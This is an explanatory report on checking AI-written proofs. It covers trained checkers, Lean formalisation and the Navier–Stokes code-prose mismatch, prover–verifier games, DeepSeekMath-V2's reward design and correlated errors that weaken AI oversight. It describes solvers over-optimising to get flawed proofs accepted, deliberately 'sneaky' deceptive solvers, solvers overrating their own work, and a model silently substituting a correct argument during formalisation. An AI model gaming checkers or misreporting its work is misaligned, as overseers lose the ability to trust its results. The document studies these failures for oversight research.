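A developer can train a checker by rewarding correct verdicts, but a checker that rejects a flawed proof because of an imaginary error then gets the full reward. Rewarding a solver for right answers has the same weakness. Kong and colleagues compared this reward with one that also depends on the checker's reasons, using the partial credits from VerifierBench. The table shows how successive versions of Intern-S2-Preview-35B performed on 94 proofs held out from training.

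| Version | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Reward for verdicts only | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Reward for verdicts and reasons | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| With more expert annotations | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| With repaired proofs added | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| With eight readings of each proof | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |

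Rewarding the checker for its reasons helped a little, though a gain of five points on 94 proofs is only a few proofs. The repaired proofs helped most. Most of the extra annotated proofs were flawed, so the checker learned to reject too much and needed examples of sound proofs to correct this. GPT-5.5-xhigh scored 70.6 on the same 94 proofs without special training. A smaller specialised checker can therefore beat a much stronger general model on material similar to its training data. This may not hold for new kinds of problem, because the training data included many proofs of the same problems used in the solver test.

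Expert annotations are expensive, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a checker without any. A model wrote each step of a proof both in prose and in the formal language Lean, and a program tested the formal steps. Every prose step before the first failure got the label "correct", and that step and all later ones got "incorrect". This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps. The checker itself reads only prose. For a flawed proof, its reward during training was

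reward = 0.7 × c × f + 0.3 × v,

where c is the share of correct steps that it labels correctly, f is the same share for the incorrect steps, and v is 1 if its overall verdict is right. Suppose that steps 5 and 6 of a proof are incorrect and the checker flags only step 6. Then c = 1, f = 1/2 and v = 1, so the reward is 0.65. Multiplying c by f means that the checker usually gains nothing on the steps by giving them all the same label.

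After 500 rounds of training, a 4-billion-parameter model had a balanced accuracy of 72.8 on Hard2Verify, compared with 63.1 for the same model trained on the human labels in PRM800K. On ProcessBench, the model trained on PRM800K did better, scoring 83.0 against 74.9, probably because PRM800K consists of the same kind of short-answer problem. After a longer run on mostly other data, the small model scored 79.0 on Hard2Verify, close to Claude Opus 5, but only 71.8 on IMO-GradingBench, where the commercial models scored above 80.

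### Breaking the proof into pieces

A checker has many chances to miss an error in a long proof. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* describes a method in which a model first rewrites the proof as a set of small modules, still in ordinary language. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and an argument for that conclusion. It also lists the other modules whose conclusions it uses, and these dependencies may not be circular. A checker examines each module separately, taking the conclusions it relies on as given. Finally, a model collects the reported problems and decides which are serious enough to reject the proof.

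The paper gives an example from the hardest problem of the 2024 IMO. An early lemma showed that a set S can't contain both a number d and −d. A later lemma treated this as meaning that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, because {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. In a long proof, many pages may separate two such statements, and by then the stronger version can sound like what was proved. The module put the exact premise next to the conclusion, and the checker caught the difference.

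On Hard2Verify, with GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs, this method and an ordinary prompt both found around 90 percent of the incorrect steps, but the modules wrongly flagged 28 percent fewer steps. The advantage was clearer on a set of 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error, where the modules found more of the 109 known errors than the ordinary prompt did. Both methods still missed roughly 40 percent of these errors after eight runs and raised several other complaints per paper. Some of those complaints may be correct, since the authors had disclosed only the errors they knew about.

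A third test used 16 proofs in which referees had found 24 errors, all from the second round of First Proof. The checker, GPT-5.5, had to locate each error and explain it correctly. A single run found 66 percent of the errors with modules and 54 percent without, a difference of about three errors. The two methods were almost equally precise, with roughly three quarters of each method's complaints matching an error the referees had found.

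The method's weak point is the rewriting step, where a model can repair a flaw while tidying up the proof. This is the same silent repair problem at an earlier stage. To reduce the risk, another model call compares the rewritten proof with the original and corrects any differences.

In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) has an agent expand each step of a proof into a detailed argument and record whether each fact it uses comes from the proof itself, outside literature or elementary background knowledge. The agent must give a proof or a precise source for every outside fact. A step stays open until the agent has justified it in this way, and the agent rejects a step outright only if it can state a specific flaw and then confirm it on a second look. It accepts the proof once every step is justified and rejects it after five rounds without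 progress.

On 21 attempts at First Proof problems, the agent rejected all ten flawed proofs and accepted eight of the eleven sound ones. The three false alarms came from conventions that specialists leave unstated. In one case, experts take for granted that a certain kind of group consists of matrices. The general definition doesn't guarantee this, so the agent rejected the proof.

The evidence for the method is thin. A checker that misses one flawed proof in five would still reject ten out of ten flawed proofs about 11 percent of the time. A simpler version that read the proofs sentence by sentence, without the record of sources, also got 18 of the 21 right. It missed one error and raised two false alarms. Sun reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 correctly when asked to find "any flaws or nontrivial gaps", but he suspects that its training included the problems and expert comments,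 which were public by then.

### Repeated readings and shared mistakes

In the last row of the training table, a proof passes only if all eight readings accept it. This rule raised the share of flawed proofs that the checker rejected from 77.0 to 85.0 percent, while the share of sound proofs that it accepted fell only from 81.4 to 79.4 percent.

If the eight readings were independent, the change would have been enormous. A single reading misses 23 percent of the flawed proofs, so all eight would miss

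0.23⁸ ≈ 0.000008,

or fewer than one in 100,000. The checker actually missed 15 percent. Independent readings would also have ruined its performance on sound proofs, because 0.814⁸ is about 0.19, and it would have accepted fewer than one in five.

The readings are therefore strongly correlated. The figures are consistent with a checker that always accepts 15 percent of the flawed proofs, accepts another 16 percent half of the time, and always rejects the rest. Its average miss rate would be 15 + 8 = 23 percent. Eight readings would remove nearly all of the 8 points that come from inconsistent verdicts, but more readings would not reduce the other 15 points, because the checker misses those errors every time.

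Using different models may not solve this, because they can share mistakes too. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues kept 200 of their proofs as a test in which a checker must label every step correctly. The four commercial models each did so for between 71.7 and 80.3 percent of the proofs. All four failed on the same 26 proofs, though the expected number would be less than one if their failures were independent.

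Claude Opus 5 reviewed 60 flagged steps from the two largest classes of mathematical error without seeing the labels, and judged 26 of them to be sound. Some of those 26 may be mislabeled, because the labels come from the Lean version of each step, which can fail for technical reasons even when the mathematics is correct. But Claude Opus 5 is also one of the four models in the test, so an error that it and the other models all miss would look like a bad label in this review.

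## Formal proof as an error detector

Language models that check proofs miss some of the same errors, and asking the same model again only partly solves this. An ordinary program can check a formal proof without judgement by testing every inference against exact rules. OpenAI used the formal language Lean for its recent results.

### How Lean works

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof. This one is complete:

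```lean
theorem sum_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a :=
  Nat.add_comm a b
```

The first line names the theorem, introduces two natural numbers a and b (which include 0 in Lean), and states that a + b = b + a. The proof, which comes after `:=`, applies `Nat.add_comm`, a theorem from Lean's library, to a and b. If the proof had used `Nat.mul_comm a b` instead, Lean would have rejected the file, because that theorem is about multiplication.

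In longer proofs, people and language models mostly write short commands that tell Lean to search for the routine steps. The search programs may have bugs, but their output goes to the kernel, a small program that checks each inference. A reader therefore has to trust the kernel but not the author of the proof, which is important when the author is a language model.

Every proof also rests on axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on. For the four theorems in uda-lab's *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, which concern the equations of fluid motion, the list contains only Lean's three standard axioms. One of them lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection. The list would also include `sorryAx` if a proof had used `sorry`, a keyword that stands in for a missing argument. Lean compiles such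 a file with a warning, so someone who checks only that the file compiles could mistake an unfinished proof for a finished one.

*Comparator*, a tool for judging Lean proofs, runs the submitted code in a sandbox and can have a second kernel, nanoda, check the proof too. A false proof would then pass only if both kernels accepted it.

### What a pass guarantees

When a proof checker accepts a proof, the formal statement is guaranteed to follow from the listed axioms, barring a bug in the kernel. This is far stronger evidence than a language model's approval. But the guarantee doesn't cover the accompanying paper, whose theorem may differ in meaning from the formal statement and whose argument may be invalid.

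A statement's meaning can change in Lean because Lean assigns values to many expressions that mathematicians leave undefined. In Lean's natural numbers, 5 − 7 equals 0. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a subtler example. Let n be the least natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers, and let r = 1/(n + 1). No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 always solve the equation, so r is undefined. But Lean's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, which makes n = 0 and r = 1. Lean then accepts a proof that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The kernel has checked the proof correctly, but a reader might take the pass as evidence that r exists.

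A model can also change the argument when it formalises a proof. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1, and asked for a Lean version. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 this gives −1, while the polynomial equals 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which proves the claim because neither factor is negative when x ≥ −1. The model used the correct factorisation without being asked to, and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted it could easily conclude that the original proof was sound.

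Language models silently repair proofs when they check prose, but in formalization the usual procedure encourages it. The model revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, and nothing tests whether the code still follows the text. If the prose proof is wrong, a faithful translation can never pass, so the model can succeed only by finding another argument. Much like a final-answer check, a Lean pass therefore confirms the theorem without confirming the written proof.

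### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and a Millennium Prize problem asks whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it can. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a smooth external force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches, and its speed grows without bound in a finite time while the energy stays finite. An unreleased model wrote the 166-page prose proof, and GPT-6 Astra produced the Lean version. OpenAI published the Lean code as *NavierStokesAndEuler* and describes it as a formalisation of the paper's results.

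Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean version gave mathematicians confidence in the result, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* argued that it removes the need to take OpenAI's word for the mathematics. Gregory Eyink, a mathematical physicist at Johns Hopkins, was more cautious about the paper. In Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, he said he didn't think anyone had completely verified the proof yet, "certainly not on the human side".

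In October, Bastounis and colleagues showed that the prose and the code differ. Their clearest example is Lemma 8.6, which concerns functions that repeat in two directions, like a pattern on tiles. Given such a function F with average value zero, the proof needs the function φ, also with average zero, whose rate of change along a fixed direction v = (√2 − 1, 1) is F. The lemma limits how large φ and its derivatives can be:

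- prose: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖G‖ᵣ is the largest size that G or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches, and the constants Cₘ and Kₘ don't depend on F. The Lean estimate is weaker because it requires bounds on five extra derivatives of F instead of four. Suppose F and its first four derivatives never exceed 1 but the fifth derivative reaches 1,000. For m = 0, the prose lemma limits φ to C₀, while the Lean lemma limits it only to 1,000 K₀.

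The difference comes from the two proofs. Both write F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. To get φ, they divide each wave by a number that may be small, which can enlarge it by a factor of about 1 + |k|. Each extra derivative of F gains back one such factor. Four extra derivatives leave terms that shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, and five leave terms that shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)⁴. In two dimensions, the number of pairs k of size about r grows in proportion to r, so the totals behave like

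Σ r · 1/r³ = Σ 1/r² and Σ r · 1/r⁴ = Σ 1/r³.

Both sums are finite, so four derivatives are enough if the prose is correct about how small the divisors can be. The mismatch therefore doesn't suggest that Lemma 8.6 is false. But the Lean code doesn't prove the lemma as the paper states it, and if a later line of the paper needs the stronger version, the code doesn't verify that line either.

In a second, larger mismatch, the paper bounds a term involving the fluid's pressure, but the corresponding Lean theorem has a different bound with an additional quantity. The Lean proof also takes a different route, which avoids a theorem that the paper cites. Lean can't accept a citation in place of a proof, so the model may have chosen what was easier to prove in full.

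The team took two weeks of detailed checking to find the mismatch, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had used for the formalisation, identified the mismatch in Lemma 8.6 in under four minutes when the researchers asked about it. But they had told it which lemma they suspected, so this is weak evidence that it could find such mismatches on its own.

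Deutschlandfunk Nova reports that OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy. According to the Hindustan Times, the company says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. This may well be true, but then the Lean code verifies only one of them. Hansen, who led the study, believes that the code solves the problem but takes no position on the prose. In *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift in Openai Navier-stokes Proof Error*, Reed (2026) quotes him as calling the prose neither wrong nor correct and saying that both versions may provide a solution.

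Later readers have questioned how well OpenAI understood the paper. IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, a Chinese report from 17 October that draws on Scientific American, describes a growing view among experts that the proof doesn't follow the approach of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, although OpenAI's account had suggested it did. The mathematician Gonzalo Cao-Labora thinks the resemblance may be mostly superficial. The Hindustan Times reports that Kevin Buzzard complained at a Royal Society meeting on 29 October that AI laboratories were doing only one part of the job.

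People also disagree about whether OpenAI answered the right question. The official problem has four versions, and OpenAI proved the two that allow an external force. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, describes this as a controversial loophole, but one that seems to make the proof eligible for the prize. Many mathematicians care more about whether a fluid can break down without such a force, which remains open. Lean can't settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept the formal theorem.

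### Coverage and cost

OpenAI reports that finding the Navier–Stokes proof took 88 hours and that formalising and verifying it took another 17, about 16 percent of the total. These figures measure elapsed time. About 10,000 agents ran at once to find the proof, and OpenAI gives no comparable number for the formalisation. Science News reports that OpenAI researchers put the cost of running the agents at millions of dollars.

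People would have needed far longer to write the Lean version. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a blog post, estimates 132,800 person-hours, based on 800 hours for each page of the paper. That is about 66 years of full-time work for one person. A reader commenting below the post puts the computing cost of the formalisation at $1 million to $2 million but gives no source. Even if that is roughly right, 17 hours is still a large improvement in speed.

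An AI model formalised Fermat's last theorem in 11 days, according to The Week's *The controversy over OpenAI's maths miracle*. Bastounis and colleagues report that Anthropic's formalisation of that theorem has 13 million lines of Lean code. Nobody is likely to read that much code to check whether it follows a written proof.

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results, each with a Lean proof. They include new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space, a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture about groups, and the construction of a non-sofic group, a kind of group not previously known to exist. An internal version of Astra found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalised them. The $2,000 that OpenAI quotes for these results covers only the search for solutions, not the formalisation.

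Experts still found fault with the August manuscripts. Scientific American reports that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent literature without citing them properly. A Lean check can't detect a missing citation because citations don't affect whether a theorem follows from its axioms.

Coverage was much lower in OpenAI's October release, where about 42 percent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae. If the percentage refers to the 372 families of results, about 156 had a formal proof and 216 didn't. For the unformalised results, a reader has only the prose and any informal checks of it, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of these results may be flawed.

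### How often autoformalisation succeeds

The success rate of autoformalisation depends on the task. In one easier task, a model receives a theorem already stated correctly in Lean, with a prose proof as a guide, and succeeds if it produces any proof that Lean accepts. A program can therefore measure the success rate automatically. Translating a whole paper faithfully is much harder, because every definition and lemma has to keep its meaning, and the code can compile even when a meaning has changed.

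Meta's attempt to translate textbooks shows how far the two measures can diverge. In spring 2026 the company announced that it had turned 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. For one book, it claimed to have formalised 56 percent of the target statements. Jack McCarthy, who examined that book, couldn't find one statement without a fatal error and put the real figure at 0 percent. Meta claimed about 60 percent for the algebraic geometry material, but Brian Nugent, who looked at it, thought the successful part consisted of results already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.

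These criticisms come from an online discussion that Bastounis and colleagues quote, not from a systematic audit, so they don't give a success rate for all 26 books. But they show that Meta's checks were inadequate. Meta had tested whether the translations were faithful, but left most of the testing to other AI models.

OpenAI's 42 percent isn't a success rate for faithful translation because it doesn't show how many of the other results the company tried to formalise, or how closely the completed proofs follow the manuscripts. Experts could estimate that rate by comparing a random sample of lemmas from the papers with their formal versions. The Navier–Stokes study can't supply it because the researchers checked two passages that they had reason to suspect.

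Bastounis and colleagues also argue that perfectly reliable translation is impossible. Their proof uses definitions like the one of n above, but with more complicated equations. A faithful translator must determine whether such an n exists, because otherwise it might translate a meaningless claim into a provable one. Even a machine that could decide, for each n, whether the equation has a solution would have to try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and it would never finish if every equation had one. The paper shows that no program can determine whether n exists for all such definitions, even if it can decide whether any given program eventually stops.

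This result rules out only a translator that handles every possible text correctly. Mathematicians can't resolve every such definition either, and few papers depend on one. A translator could also decline the cases it can't resolve. The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof have a more ordinary cause: a model can pass the Lean check without following the paper.

Another option is to start with the Lean proof and write the prose from it. Woit reports in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that other groups were using AI agents to do this within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release. The advantage is that a valid argument exists before anyone tries to explain it. But Bastounis and colleagues point out that the explanation may misrepresent the code, so someone still has to compare the two.

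### Whether people still need to check the prose

Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can skip most of the prose if there is a formal proof. They can read the formal statement and its definitions, confirm that these mean what they should, and let the kernel check the inferences. This may take much less work than following 166 pages. It can still be difficult. The first formal version of the Yang–Mills theorem, for example, was slightly too weak. Even so, having to check only a statement and its definitions, rather than a long argument, is a large gain for oversight.

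A formal proof saves less work for people who want to use the argument. A mathematician who uses Lemma 8.6 with four extra derivatives relies on a claim that the cited Lean code doesn't prove. Others read proofs for ideas that might work elsewhere. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, says in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Developers also train models on mathematical prose, and Bastounis and colleagues worry that accepted but faulty proofs would harm future models.

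Laboratories could reduce the problem by linking every numbered lemma in a paper to a formal statement and having someone compare each pair. That would have exposed the difference between four and five derivatives in Lemma 8.6. The comparison wouldn't show that the written proof is valid, because the code might prove the same statement in another way. Checking the written steps takes a careful reader or an informal checker, perhaps one that first splits the proof into modules, as pseudo-formalisation does.

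Some reasoning, such as the case for a research plan, has no formal version to check. When part of an argument is mathematical, a formal proof can cover that part, leaving people to check the assumptions. For example, a proof could show that a bridge will carry 40 tonnes if its steel has a certain strength, but someone would still have to test the steel.

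## Training a solver against a checker

A developer can also use a checker to train the solver. The solver writes several proofs of a statement, the checker scores them, and training makes proofs like the high-scoring ones more common. This is attractive for prose proofs, which a final-answer check can't score. But researchers usually measure a checker's accuracy on proofs from solvers that weren't trained to pass it, and that accuracy can drop sharply once a solver is.

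### Why a good checker can be a bad reward

Suppose a solver makes 100 attempts at a problem. Twenty are sound, and the checker accepts them all. The other 80 contain errors, and the checker rejects 70 of these attempts and accepts 10. An accepted proof earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0. If training eliminates the rejected proofs and increases the others in proportion, two-thirds of the solver's proofs will be sound and one-third will contain errors that the checker misses.

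| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20 | 67 |
| Flawed, and the checker catches the error | 70 | 0 |
| Flawed, and the checker misses the error | 10 | 33 |
| Share of flawed proofs that the checker catches | 87.5% | 0% |

The solver has improved a great deal. But the checker now accepts everything the solver writes, so the checker's verdicts no longer help anyone find the third of the solutions that are flawed.

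The outcome is worse on problems that the solver can't yet solve. Suppose all 100 attempts at a second problem are flawed and the checker catches 98 of them. The 2 it misses are the only attempts that earn a reward, so training pushes the solver towards proofs like them until the checker accepts all 100 attempts, all still flawed. Over both problems, the share of accepted proofs that are flawed rises from 12 in 32 (37.5 percent) to 133 in 200 (about 67 percent).

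Beyond some point, further training a solver against a checker raises the checker's score while the solver's work gets worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation. In experiments, solvers have learned to get bad answers approved. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, produced the effect deliberately by rewarding a solver only for a checker's score on school problems. They continued each round of training until fewer than 20 percent of the solver's answers were right. When they retrained the checker on the resulting solutions and started again, accuracy generally took longer to collapse.

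### Prover–verifier games

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI mainly wanted solutions that people could check. They had found that training a solver only for right answers made its solutions accurate but hard to follow. The solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately and more slowly than solutions from before the training.

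The proposed remedy was a game between a large solver and a much smaller checker, both from the GPT-4 family. In each round, the checker first learns to score solutions with right answers above solutions with wrong ones. The solver then trains in two roles, which the paper calls "helpful" and "sneaky", with an instruction specifying which one to play. In the helpful role, it gets the most reward for a right answer that the checker scores highly, and in the sneaky role, for a wrong answer that the checker scores highly. The new solutions join the checker's training data for the next round, so the checker learns from the deceptions that worked. Both models restart from their original weights at the start of each round.

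The aim is a checker that accepts the honest solver's right answers and that no solver of the same kind can fool. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game leads to such a checker. The proof assumes a solver that can produce any output and always responds optimally to the checker, which no real model does.

The checkers became harder to fool with training. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by training new deceptive solvers against the checker from each round. After the first round, none of these solvers fooled a checker a hundredth of their size (measured by the computing used in initial training) within 8,000 training steps. A checker a thousandth of the solver's size remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until round 4.

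A checker as large as the solver did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a deceptive solver can more easily predict the mistakes of a checker that resembles it, though they can't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

Seventy-five people made 15,983 judgments, again with 45 seconds for each. They judged the honest solver's work more accurately and more quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original solver's, although it solved many more of the problems. The paper also reports that people became worse at judging the deceptive solver's work, but that result comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue could explain some of the decline, and the paper calls the pilot potentially flawed.

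All of this work is on school arithmetic, and a solution counts as correct if its final answer matches the key. The checker was therefore trained to treat a solution with a faulty step as correct if its final answer was right.

The game also made the solver less accurate. It solved about 60 percent of the problems, compared with 80 percent after training for correct answers alone, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax, and suggested that it might be avoidable if one model found the solution and another rewrote it for the reader.

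Kim and Lee trained a solver for correct answers, froze it, and trained a translator to turn its solutions into a form that a small checker could judge. The translator must keep the solver's answer. Its reward is higher for a convincing version of a correct solution and lower for a convincing version of a wrong one. The translated solutions were correct 56.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.0 percent for the solver's own solutions and 22.3 percent for a single model they trained in roughly the older way.

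The tax nearly disappeared, but the benefit is uncertain because Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could judge the translations better. They observed only that the texts became shorter and better organised. The models were also small and old, and 22.3 percent is such a low score that the older method may have worked badly in this setting. The translator is required to preserve only the final answer, so it could replace a faulty argument with a sound one. That would help a reader who cares only about the answer, but it could mislead one who wants to know how well the solver reasons.

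### DeepSeekMath-V2

In early 2025, DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of R1's mathematical training, partly for fear of reward hacking. By November it was relying on one to train a model to write prose proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model learned from the scores of a trained checker.

DeepSeek began with 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs. One of its earlier models attempted them, and mathematicians scored a sample of the results. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a broadly sound one with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap got 0. The checker reads a proof without a reference solution, describes any problems and gives a score. If the experts' score is s and the checker's is s′, the checker earns

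1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that its reply has the right format.

Like any reward based only on verdicts, this one gives the checker full credit for rejecting a flawed proof even if the errors it cites don't exist. DeepSeek therefore had mathematicians grade the checker's criticisms and trained a second model to do the same. The grade reflects whether the alleged errors are real and whether they justify the score. DeepSeek multiplies the checker's reward by the second model's grade, m, which ranges from 0 to 1, so the checker gets no reward for a correct score based on imaginary errors.

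The average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the checker's scores remained as accurate as before. But the second model gave those grades, and the checker had been trained to score well with it, so some of the rise could be over-optimisation against the second model. The experiment by Kong and colleagues on rewarding a checker's reasons is better evidence for the idea because it used expert labels. The second model also does more to reduce invented errors than missed ones, because when the checker wrongly accepts a proof, there is no criticism to examine.

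The solver at first earned whatever score the checker gave its proof. But when DeepSeek asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the checker easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore made honest self-assessment part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m.

Here, s is the checker's score for the proof, s′ is the score the solver gives itself, and m is the second model's grade for the self-assessment. The table shows the reward when m = 1, the most favourable case.

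| Checker's score | Solver's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A solver that reports that its proof has failed receives a reward of 0.24, whereas final-answer training gives no reward for this. It receives more if it repairs the flaws before replying. However, the formula compares the solver's verdict with the checker's, so the incentive to report errors honestly depends on the checker's accuracy. If the solver reports a fatal error that the checker misses, its reward is 0.76, but if it does not report the error, its reward is 1.

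### Labelling harder proofs automatically

As the solver improved, its errors became harder to find, and labelling new proofs took experts longer. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with extra computing:

1. The checker reads each new proof many times.
2. If a reading reports a problem, the second model examines the criticism several times, and the criticism counts only if a majority of those examinations confirm it.
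3. If enough of the lowest-scoring readings survive, the proof gets their score as its label.
4. If no criticism survives, the label is 1.
5. Any other proof goes to an expert or is left out.

The method relies on two observations. More readings make it likelier that at least one finds a real error, and confirming an error is easier than finding it. Suppose that the checker notices a certain error in only 10 percent of its readings. If the readings are independent, the chance that at least one of 32 finds it is

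1 − 0.9³² ≈ 0.97.

Training on the resulting label can then teach the checker to find such errors in a single reading.

If the checker misses an error in all 32 readings, however, the proof is labeled 1, and the next version of the checker is trained to accept the flawed proof as correct. The procedure can therefore fix inconsistency in the checker but may reinforce its tendency to miss certain errors. In the last two rounds of training, DeepSeek used these labels and no human ones. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgments but give no agreement rate.

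For hard contest problems, the finished model writes 64 proofs and reads each one 64 times. It then revises the best ones using the criticisms, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passes all 64 readings. Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. It earned 73.8 percent of the points on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 readings, and on the other problems the model usually found the real faults in its own proofs.

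Some of the other results are weaker evidence. On DeepSeek's own set of 91 problems, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every branch of mathematics the set covered, but DeepSeek's checker graded the answers. A solver trained on a checker's scores has an obvious advantage when the same checker grades the test.

### A successor at the 2026 olympiad

NVIDIA built on this design for a system that officially entered the 2026 IMO. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained two specialised versions of the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra model. They trained one on 414,890 worked examples of proving, revising and checking, based on proofs that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written. They trained the other by reinforcement learning, using DeepSeek's reward without the self-assessment term, so only the checker's score for the proof counted. During training, GPT-5.5 graded the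 second version's work on a separate set of 133 problems. The grades rose along with the reward, which is some evidence against serious over-optimisation.

In the contest, the two specialised versions each read every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if it received full marks in all 16 readings. The system scored 30 of 42 points, one more than gold required. The official graders gave full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6.

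The system's own checkers put the total at roughly 32 points, and a separate jury of models that marked the proofs afterwards reached about the same figure. Both totals were too high, entirely because the models gave too much credit on Problems 3 and 6. Moshkov and colleagues call this a "shared blind spot" in checking by models, as opposed to noise in one checker.

Two points on two problems is weak evidence for a general blind spot. The stricter test also seems to have worked. An estimate of 32 leaves about 4 points for the two weak proofs together, but a proof that passed all 16 readings would have counted for 7 alone. So the models overrated both proofs without fully accepting either, and the system submitted them because it had nothing better. The four proofs that earned full marks are too few to show how often a unanimous panel is wrong.

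### Mistakes shared between models

The best broad evidence that models make the same mistakes comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are usually right, so a fair measure has to subtract the agreement that chance would produce. The basic form is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

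where agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. Suppose that two models each get 90 of 100 questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of the questions, and they would both be wrong on about one. If they actually agree on 96 percent, then κ = 0.14/0.18 ≈ 0.78, and they are both wrong on eight. Goel and colleagues use a refined version that also considers whether the models give the same wrong answer and how confident they are.

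They applied it to 130 models, sorted into five bands by accuracy. Within each band they compared only models from different developers, so that a common origin wouldn't inflate the result. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions didn't seem to explain much of this trend. The models date from early 2025 or before and answered multiple-choice questions, so the finding may not fully apply to proofs.

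Some of the direct evidence from proofs comes from the test by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, in which all four commercial models failed on the same 26 proofs. In the test of checkers by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5-xhigh and a much weaker model also missed mostly the same kinds of error. This is weaker evidence, because two checkers can miss the same kinds of error in different proofs.

Models also tend to favour work like their own. Goel and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which language models rated their own output too highly, and tested whether this favouritism extends to other models that make similar mistakes. Nine judge models, working without an answer key, marked answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions. Qwen2.5-72B rated 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67 percent for Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of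 the same questions, however, Llama got 51 percent right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41 percent. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, every judge still gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65.

This appears to conflict with the results of Gonzalez and colleagues, who found that checkers marking university proofs showed almost no favouritism towards models from the same developer. But their checkers had an expert marking scheme for each problem. A judge without one has to rely on its own idea of the right answer, so it can favour a related model that shares its misconception, even without recognising that model's style.

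A checker related to the solver can miss most of the solver's errors. Suppose one of the two models with 90 percent accuracy is the solver and the other is the checker, and the checker misses an error exactly when it would have got the same question wrong. On 100 questions, the solver makes ten errors, and the checker misses about one of them if the models' mistakes are unrelated but eight if κ = 0.78. Training against the related checker would discourage two of the ten errors and reward the other eight.

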